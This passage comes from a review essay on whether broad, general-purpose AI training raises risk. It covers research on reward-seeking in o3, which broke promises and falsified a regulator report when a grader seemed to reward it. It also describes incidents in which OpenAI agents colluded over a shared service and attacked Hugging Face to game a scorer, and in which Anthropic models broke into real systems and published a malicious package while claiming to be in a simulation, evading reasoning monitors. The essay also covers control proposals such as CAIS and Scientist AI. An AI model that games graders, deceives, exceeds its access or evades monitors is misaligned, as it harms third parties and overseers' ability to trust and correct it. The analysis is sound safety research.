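In both cases, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so they did not cause that dishonesty. The documents that described a grader who rewards honesty made the larger difference, which suggests that the late version could behave honestly but did so mainly when honesty seemed likely to be rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

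This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking in a leading company's model, but it has gaps. The increase was small on two of the four main sets of programming tasks, and for some pairs of parties it was uncertain or slightly negative. Most of the tasks were short. On tests designed to bring out reasoning about graders, the early and late versions both reasoned openly about them in about 30% of transcripts. The researchers don't trust such tests much, because a model may recognise them. In one such test, described in OpenAI's shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a user asked for a random odd number, a stray note indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

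The evidence also comes from a single training run, and vigji did not find the effect in Olmo 3. The Olmo 3 result counts against a general law that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers, but negative results from this method are hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before the measurement became reliable, and they warn that a negative result on a new model might only reflect a poor set-up.

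The o3 experiment varies the amount of training, not its breadth, because it compares four versions from the same run, with each later version having received more training. The result is compatible with the prediction that varied training favours reward-seeking, but it would look the same if variety made no difference.

### Experiments that vary breadth

To isolate the effect of breadth on goals, researchers need to train identical models on few or many environments with the same budget, then compare what the models pursue. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) has the right design for the training half of this experiment. It trained one model on 20,000 problems from a single programming environment and another on 5,000 problems from each of four, and the second model did significantly better on unfamiliar kinds of test. In *Task diversity produces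 systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), more varied tasks also improved transfer, both to new tasks and back to earlier ones, but hindered continual learning as the tasks kept changing. Both papers measure skill, so they don't show how breadth affects goals.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests which goals agents learn in small simulated worlds. In one of them, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is nearly always in the same corner of a maze. The mouse might learn to seek cheese or to go to that corner, and on ordinary levels both goals lead to the same behaviour. The researchers varied the share of training levels in which the cheese was somewhere else. Agents that did badly on such levels had usually gone to the corner, so they could still navigate but were pursuing the wrong goal. Training that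 concentrated on the levels where an agent fell furthest short of the reward it could have earned prevented this more effectively than training on levels drawn at random.

In the maze, variety protects against the mouse learning the wrong goal only if the cheese's position varies. A mouse that always heads for the corner stops earning rewards once the cheese moves, so training can correct it. A million new mazes with the cheese in the same corner would not correct the mouse, because heading for the corner would still be rewarded.

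Højmark and colleagues argue that this remedy may not remove reward-seeking. A model that correctly works out what each grader rewards will score well in every environment, so adding environments gives training nothing to correct. If they are right, broad training should remove mistaken goals that earn high scores only in particular circumstances, but not reward-seeking.

*Physics of RL* outlines a direct test on language models. Researchers would choose environments in which reasoning about the grader gives an advantage, and fine-tune a model so that it sometimes reasons that way from the start, which would avoid a huge training run. They would train the model on each environment separately to measure how much the habit transfers to the others, and then on groups of environments. If variety favours reward-seeking, the habit should be able to start out weaker and still become dominant when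 more environments are included.

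## What systems in use show about benefits and harms

Controlled experiments mostly use small models and artificial tasks. General-purpose systems have now also produced results outside the laboratory, including a proof of the best-known open problem in mathematics and several break-ins at real companies. For each result, it matters whether breadth helped produce it, or whether capability, autonomy or human error would have been enough without it.

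### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero. Their location determines how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given number.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independently written checkers had accepted every step and two other tools had confirmed that the theorem matched the standard Lean statement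 of the Riemann Hypothesis.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran four checks of his own and found no error. But his 265-page draft explanation, dated 22 November, only reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements and proves none of them outright. A much shorter Lean version, of 76,000 lines, appeared three days later.

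*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he chose the approach and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's proof of that version uses a function with repeated zeros at the same point, which one can check by differentiating. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method did not carry over. Alpöge had a toy problem in which two very different ideas worked together, and he steered the work towards a similar setting for the real problem. This led him and Claude to try replacing the repeated zeros with chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$, which Alpöge expected to astonish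 other mathematicians.

A person did less of the work in an August paper by Claude (2026) on the same function. The software developer Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, but the model produced the argument and verified it.

Breadth within mathematics probably helped with the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge was struck by how many parts of number theory the proof brings together. Terence Tao, quoted by Williams, had said in March that a proof would need either new mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. But nothing suggests that Claude's knowledge of law or cooking contributed. Nobody has trained a model of the same size on mathematics alone, so it is unknown whether such a model would have done as well.

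People also disagree about how far this ability extends. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argued that the methods should work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. Williams thinks the skill may hardly extend beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that a model could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics in the same month. Theoretical physics is a different field, but it is so close to mathematics that the result does little to settle the disagreement.

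Williams also recalls that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a hypothetical AI agent that, when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, converts the solar system into computing machinery. The real proof did not require this, which supports Drexler's view that even very hard problems can be bounded tasks, but only weakly, because a person was directing the work and the model had no means of acquiring such resources.

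### Paid work

Software can't check most paid work the way a proof checker checks a proof. In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People judge whether an AI agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

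Breadth allows one system to attempt all 240 projects, and nobody would train a specialist for a single freelance job. But Opus 5.5 is also a general-purpose model, so Fable 5.2's lead over it comes from greater capability.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round, in which none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

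Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, however, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A report that misses its main finding may still earn most of the marks but be of little use, so an average score of 82% doesn't mean that a model can take over 82% of the job.

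Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores can differ from what a model can do at work: many benchmarks compare new models with older ones rather than with people, they often favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for them. These reasons fit Williams's doubt better than they fit Yudkowsky's expectation, though Yudkowsky's claim covered only things that can be tested.

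### Skill in programming and skill in attack

Capability spillover happens when training for one ability also produces another that the developers did not aim for. Claude Mythos Preview is a clear example. Because the model was so good at hacking, Anthropic released it in April 2026 only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* attributes this skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, not to specific training in attacking software. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

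Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit security flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear whether Mythos was better at finding them in practice.

This kind of spillover occurs between closely related skills, so a specialised coding model would have it too. Moonshot filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but this removed only part of the spillover. The spillover also has benefits, since a company can use the same skill to find and repair weaknesses in its own software before anyone attacks it.

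### The OpenAI agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a practice program through a known flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but they shared a service for installing software, and some of them used it as a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

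Many of the agents had an impossible task because the flaw they were supposed to use could not be exploited. They soon worked out what the hidden strings were, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

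This is reward-seeking on a large scale. Some agents accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, a behaviour that the theoretical models leave out. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, yet over 90% of those already established on the message board quickly joined in.

METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigators could not query the main model involved. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, so the account provides no evidence on whether broad training was responsible.

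### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. It later found a fourth case while gathering transcripts for METR. The instructions in all four cases stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

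Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. But in September it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, so Anthropic's researchers restarted it from various points in the transcript with the evidence altered. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

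Two other models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped unprompted once it identified the target as real, but continued the attack in most reruns.

Several factors contributed to both companies' incidents:

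| Factor | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Some tasks were impossible, and a shared service let the agents communicate | The internet connection was open although the instructions denied it |
| Autonomy | Hundreds of agents worked for days and assigned tasks to one another | Single agents worked for 10 to 34 hours with no person taking part |
| Capability | The agents broke into a well-known company's servers | The models broke into several organisations' systems |
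| Breadth | The agents read a research paper for clues, organised projects and recruited one another | Mythos 5 dealt with email accounts, online payments and software publishing as well as hacking |

The models were all trying to do well on a narrow exercise, so broad objectives contributed little to the incident. Their broad knowledge and reach contributed more, as the argument for instrumental convergence would suggest. Mythos 5 needed an email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy the phone number required to register one. A system that could only analyse programs for flaws could not have done this. But a security model made by fine-tuning a general model probably could have, so using a "specialised" model would not necessarily have prevented the incident.

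Anthropic believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented all four cases. That may be so, but a model can also misbehave without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions on the live internet in that test too. In both companies' tests and the UK one, the models were doing security exercises without the safeguards that protect released products, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often similar ones happen in ordinary use.

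### Many users and few models

When one model serves many purposes, a single fault can affect all of them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT at the time, for purposes ranging from programming to health advice.

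Using models from several companies protects against errors less than one might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they picked wrong answers at random on four-option questions, they would agree a third of the time. A firm that accepted any answer on which two models agreed would therefore accept about 60 errors, instead of 33, out of every 100 questions that both got wrong.

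Kim and colleagues found that larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models had different designs and came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They also found that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them. This is a problem for any plan to have one general model check another.

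Shared errors can be harmful even if the shared system is better than what it replaces. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that if competing employers all rank applicants with the same algorithm, they can end up with worse hires overall than if each used a less accurate method of its own. When they share an algorithm, an applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects is also more likely to be rejected by the next.

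The market is also concentrated. In December 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through paid interfaces. General-purpose models encourage this concentration because a developer can spread the huge cost of training over all kinds of customers. Models that anyone can download and run reduce dependence on these three companies, but they don't necessarily make errors less similar across systems.

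Specialised products can create the same kind of dependence. Many organisations relied on CrowdStrike's software for a single task, security. In July 2024 a faulty update to it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks.

### Harms from specialised systems

Recommendation algorithms are among the most influential specialised systems. They only rank posts or videos, usually by how likely a person is to respond to them. Smitha Milli and colleagues, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), compared what Twitter's algorithm showed people with what they would have seen in chronological order. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. People did not say they preferred the political posts the algorithm chose.

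The effect on people's opinions is less certain. When Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) switched thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election, they found no significant change in political polarisation. But an experiment on individuals can't detect every effect on a whole society, such as politicians and newspapers becoming angrier because anger gets attention.

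A hospital algorithm provides firmer evidence of harm. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Correcting this would have raised the share of chosen patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program was narrow, had no autonomy and predicted costs fairly accurately. It caused harm because it was designed to predict costs, while the hospitals wanted to find the patients who needed extra care.

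People can use specialised scientific tools to cause harm. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who use machine learning to design drugs, reported that they had changed their program to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including a known nerve agent. The team did not synthesise any of them. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues showed that protein-design programs could alter dangerous proteins enough to get past the screening software that DNA suppliers used. They worked with the software's makers to improve it.

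Jonas Sandbrink's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse* (2023) distinguishes the risks of chatbots from those of biological design tools. Chatbots may enable more people to cause biological harm, while design tools may increase the harm an expert could do. Replacing general systems with specialised ones would reduce the danger from chatbots but not from design tools. The two dangers combine if a general agent can operate a design tool for someone who lacks the training to use it.

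### Why observation cannot isolate generality

The broadest systems in use are also the most capable and the most autonomous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could program, plan and persuade, they included some of OpenAI's strongest models, and they worked without a person approving their steps. Comparing them with a weak chess program, which lacks breadth, capability and autonomy, cannot show whether breadth caused the harm.

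Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 case gave each model the same scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. All three are general-purpose models, so differences in breadth are unlikely to explain the gap. Anthropic thinks changes to its training environments may have helped. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is uncertain how they would behave in a real case.

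Self-driving cars are autonomous but narrow, and their record is mixed. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) reported that in 56.7 million miles of driving, the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Its competitor Cruise suspended its driverless service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Crashes per mile and break-ins per security test can't be compared directly, so these records don't show whether narrow systems are safer than broad ones.

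Counting reported incidents is no better, because the count depends on who looks for them. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the company's four cases. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, but most came from settings where a model had little opportunity to attack anyone. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's July warning that the cases were not "a controlled, experimental comparison".

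Evidence that today's general models are safe is also weak. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that do not appear in the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

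Anthropic's findings about its own incidents support these doubts. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of behaviour this serious. Automated monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated references to a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. And if the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do enough damage, it will become less safe to assume the risk is low as models become more capable.

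## Proposals for broad usefulness without a general-purpose agent

METR judged that Anthropic's models posed a low risk mainly because their capabilities were limited, and those limits are temporary. Several researchers have proposed ways to get the usefulness of general-purpose AI without building a single system that is broad, highly capable and autonomous. Their proposals restrict different properties, so enforcing them would require measuring different things.

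### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler made the most detailed of these proposals in his 2019 report. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, general capability comes from a large collection of services instead of from one mind. Each service does a bounded task on request, such as translating a text or reading an X-ray. As developers add services, the collection covers more of what people want done, until it is as general as any AGI could be.

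The collection can keep growing because it includes services that develop new ones. If a hospital wanted a program to read a new kind of scan, development services would interpret the request, gather requirements from the doctors, propose a design, and train and test the program. Other services would monitor and upgrade the finished program. The program would not need the ability to build AI or modify itself.

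Drexler thinks AI could progress very rapidly without any system rewriting itself. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate the tasks that make up AI research, and better tools would then help people make better tools. He wants this account to replace the older scenario in which one agent keeps improving its own mind until nobody can control it.

His report sketches how services could share the work of engineering design. For a footbridge, the scheme might look like this:

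| Service | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The town's wishes, in words and sketches | An informal description: a bridge for walkers and cyclists, with room for boats |
| Specification | The informal description | 60 metres long, 4 metres wide, 5 metres above the water, able to carry 500 kg per square metre |
| Generation | The specification and a library of earlier designs | Hundreds of candidate designs |
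| Simulation | One candidate | Its stresses, its movement in wind and its cost |
| Approval model | One candidate | A prediction of what residents and officials would object to |
| Comparison | All the results | A few good designs, with the costs, benefits and risks of each |

The town then picks a design, or explains what is wrong with all of them and starts another round. Engineers can test the simulator on existing bridges, compare it with a rival simulator, or replace it without changing the other services. Drexler argues that a single agent would have to do all of this work too, but where people couldn't see it.

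Even a system that only gives advice could do harm if it learned to manipulate people. Suppose one design is worth 10 points to the town and has a 50% chance of going ahead if the adviser describes it honestly. Another is worth 8 points but has a 90% chance if the adviser plays down its risks. If developers reward the adviser for what happens, it gets an average of 5 points for honesty and 7.2 for manipulation. Drexler would instead reward it for how good a design would be if the town built it. The adviser then gets 10 points for the honest advice and 8 for the manipulative advice, so it gains nothing by persuading people. The developers still need a reliable estimate of each design's value, and Drexler warns that competition may favour advisers whose advice is appealing rather than good.

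Predicting what residents will object to takes broad knowledge of people, but the task is still bounded. Translation, an example Drexler uses in his reply to instrumental convergence, is bounded in the same way. He cites a Google translation network from 2016 that handled 12 language pairs. It had no more parameters than a network for a single pair, and its translations were nearly as good. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages produced similar activity inside the network, so it had learned something general about meaning. But Drexler warns that similar understanding could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to pursue unlimited profits.

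Drexler admits several other dangers. Criminals could use the services, and companies could use them to make products more addictive. Services that interact closely might together start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. People could also use powerful development services to build the kind of agent his scheme is meant to avoid. Drexler sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and thinks somebody will probably build such an agent unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that by then people will have strong AI services to help control it.

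The scheme also relies on services to check one another. Drexler argues that systems are unlikely to conspire if they have different training, information and objectives, and no memory of earlier rounds. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had similar objectives and a shared message board, so their case doesn't refute him. But OpenAI had intended to keep those agents apart, which suggests that his conditions are hard to maintain. Even without a conspiracy, a critic can miss an error because, as Elliot Kim and colleagues found, models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

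### Objections to dividing up the work

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler and published his objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe, and weak ones hard to combine into a system that could compete with a unified agent.

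Many tasks are hard to divide among specialised services. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's view in mind, and that impression changed as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could understand the view while another wrote the comments. Even the bridge is harder to divide than it appears in the table, because changing one number in the specification can force every other service to redo its work. For example, if a wheelchair ramp may rise only one metre in every 20, raising the deck by a metre for taller boats adds 20 metres of ramp at each end, which may take up land that residents want to keep.

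Ngo allows that a capable system could have parts, but argues that people are poor at deciding what the parts should be and that training usually finds a better arrangement. OpenAI's programming results somewhat support this view, since o3 scored far higher than o1-ioi without engineers dividing the problems into subtasks, though o3 was also newer and had more training.

Ngo also objects that people use the same memory, language and reasoning for most of their jobs. If many services needed these abilities, developers would save money by building them once. A system that could also pick up new tasks quickly wouldn't need retraining for each one. Ngo argues that such a system would be the kind of AGI people were originally worried about, rather than a service.

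A coordinator must also decide which services to use and what to do when their results conflict. If nobody has planned the task in advance, the coordinator needs a broad understanding of the world, and a long project may require it to plan months ahead. A coordinator with its own goal could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo expects companies to remove people from the process once human involvement no longer improves the results, and perhaps to give the whole system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous, and considered it more relevant than other threats. Ngo expected him to propose dividing the coordinator into bounded services too, in which case they would disagree mainly about how much the division would reduce performance.

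In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described how specialised services could together pursue a goal without a single coordinator. In his example, one service predicts how a business plan would affect a company's earnings, and another generates plans that score well on that prediction. Other services predict whether a panel of people would find a plan legal and ethical, and divide it into jobs. No single service has the goal of enriching the company, but together they plan and act towards it, much as a chief executive would. Dividing the work this way leaves points where a person can step in, but Carlsmith expected competition to push people out of those roles as the machines became faster.

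### What foundation models changed

Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-2. In 2023 the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler had missed the importance of foundation models, which developers pretrain once and then adapt to many tasks. Many readers had pictured a separate model trained from scratch for each task, an approach Barnett considered extremely wasteful once training became expensive.

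He illustrated this with two imaginary economies. In the first, automating each task costs $1 trillion, so companies proceed slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. In the second, a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. Automating the first task costs $1 trillion in both economies, but automating ten tasks costs $10 trillion in the first and $1.009 trillion in the second. In the second economy, almost nothing is automated until the general model exists, and then automation can spread very quickly.

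Barnett still expected specialised systems, because running a huge model for a simple job wastes money. A company could fine-tune a general model for translation and then compress it, while a system that ran a business might need to stay as general as possible. The specialised systems would all be built from a few general models made by a few rich companies. That could make development easier to regulate, but a fault in one general model could affect every service built on it.

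Drexler reassessed his report in the same year. He had imagined specialised services running on specialised systems, but a single language model could now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, since developers can give a general model a focused role through fine-tuning or instructions. He granted that this considerably weakened his argument that a unified system would be too complex to build, and that general agents seemed easier to achieve than he had thought. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable, or safer, than a group of task-focused ones.

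His revised view is closer to how companies use AI today, but it gives up some of the safety of his original proposal. Google's 2016 network could not have hacked a computer, whatever anyone asked of it, but a translation service that runs on a general model may well be able to. Only its training, instructions and limited access keep it to translation. Experiments on unlearning suggest that developers often suppress unwanted abilities without removing them.

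### Commercial pressure

Carlsmith compared the incentives to build general and specialised systems. Specialised systems can be better at their tasks, just as the best cameras take better pictures than phones. They may also be safer. A system that excelled at one kind of scientific research but couldn't hack, invest or manipulate people would seem much less dangerous than a general one, and about as useful for curing cancer.

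A single general-purpose system can still be more convenient than several specialised ones, which is why people carry a phone instead of a separate camera, torch and microphone. A general robot can keep working when a factory changes its product, and one personal assistant is easier to deal with than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel. Some jobs, such as designing a good railway system, also have too few examples to train a specialised system directly, so broad training followed by fine-tuning may be the only practical way to automate them.

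The systems that worried Carlsmith most have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with more power. They needn't be general. A system good only at hacking could copy itself onto computers around the world, and one good only at biology could design a virus. Building narrower systems would therefore reduce the danger without removing it. Carlsmith expected companies to build planning systems mainly because planning is useful. He also cautioned that people have a poor record of guessing which human abilities a machine will need for a human task.

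In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the technology writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tool AIs, which only supply information and leave people to approve and carry out every action. Branwen argued that waiting for a person is slow and that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent. An agent can decide which data to learn from, which experiment to run and how long to think about a hard question.

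A good tool may recommend that its users turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal uses the available resources well, and the AI is one of those resources. If a town asks for the cheapest way to maintain its bridge for 50 years, the best plan may be to let the AI read the sensors, order the repairs and pay the contractors. The tool could give that answer without any desire for power, because the answer may be correct.

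Agency can also emerge from training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

Branwen's economic prediction has held up well, since the leading companies now sell agents. The claim about intelligence is only partly right. Language models get most of their knowledge from predicting fixed text, which involves no action, and AlphaFold predicts protein structures extremely well without acting on anything. Giving up agents would therefore make AI much less useful for work such as programming, where a system has to try things and see what happens, but would make very little difference to work such as predicting protein structures.

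### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system with very broad knowledge and no agency. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions available to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most cases of lost control. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only possible action would be to give the probability of an answer.

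A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. An ordinary image classifier is not, because its training only makes its probabilities more accurate. If developers counted mistakes on one kind of image twice, the classifier would acquire a slight preference for avoiding those mistakes. A language model that has only learned to predict text also has no goals in this sense, but developers usually add some when they train it to follow instructions and please users.

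Scientist AI has two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that fit the data well and have short descriptions. An inference machine answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions according to their weights.

This averaging is useful if Scientist AI acts as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Suppose the agent wants to delete some old files. One theory, with 90% of the weight, is that nobody uses them, which would make the chance of harm 1%. Another, with 10% of the weight, is that a hospital still depends on them, which would make the chance of harm 80%. The weighted average is 8.9%, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% would block the deletion. A system that used only the more likely theory would report a risk of 1% and allow it.

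A forecast can serve as an action, as when a prediction about an election changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose asking the AI for probabilities in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. They would also allow some narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, if their knowledge and possible actions were limited enough, but they warn that narrow agents might collude.

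Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge that someone could easily turn Scientist AI into an agent. A simple program could ask it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Another instance of Scientist AI could refuse dangerous questions, but they think laws would be necessary too. A guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so a company would need two leading systems instead of one.

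The proposal is a research plan with little evidence to support it. Researchers had applied its statistical methods only to specialised theories short enough for fairly small networks to generate. But the plan seriously challenges the view that AI is dangerous because of its breadth, since a guardrail that has to predict every kind of harm needs more breadth than most agents do.

### Restricting the combination

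In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes AGI as the overlap of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He opposes building any system that combines all three until people can guarantee that it is secure. He would accept AlphaGo, which is capable but narrow, and a small language model, which is general but weak. Systems with two of the properties would need stronger safeguards. He calls the permitted systems "Tool AI" and argues that they could provide almost everything people want from AGI.

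None of these properties has an agreed scale, so it would be hard to prove that a company had violated a limit on them. Aguirre would therefore also limit computing power, to $10^{27}$ operations for training a model and $10^{20}$ operations per second for running it. Inspectors can count chips far more easily than tasks. But computing power doesn't measure breadth, so a giant weather model could exceed the limits, and a broad agent could stay below them as training methods improve.

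In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, proposed a "humanist superintelligence". He wanted systems that would outperform humans on particular problems and tend to be domain-specific, rather than an unlimited, highly autonomous entity. His main examples were medicine, clean energy and a personal AI companion.

The companion is hardly domain-specific, since people would ask it about anything. Even the medical example depends on general models. MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system Microsoft presented earlier in 2025, was a procedure for directing such models, and it did best with OpenAI's o3. It solved up to about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors without access to books or colleagues. The product was specialised, but anyone with access to o3 still had a general system. Suleyman's proposal would restrict breadth more effectively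 if it applied to the underlying model as well as to the product.

The proposals differ in what an inspector would have to check:

| Proposal | What it restricts | What it leaves unrestricted | What an inspector would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI Services | The scope and duration of each task | The breadth of the whole collection | Whether each task is bounded, and what the coordinator can do |
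| Scientist AI | Goals and actions | Breadth and intelligence | Whether the system has acquired goals |
| Keep the Future Human | High autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Systems that lack at least one of them | All three properties, or computing power as a substitute |
| Humanist superintelligence | Breadth and autonomy | Capability within a domain | Where a domain ends, and whether the limit covers the model or only the product |

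Only Aguirre and Suleyman need a measure of generality. Drexler benefits from not needing one, since people can usually tell whether a task has a deadline and a budget. Bengio and colleagues benefit less, because goals inside a network are at least as hard to detect as generality. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to measure just one kind of goal, reward-seeking, in a few models.

### Generality in law

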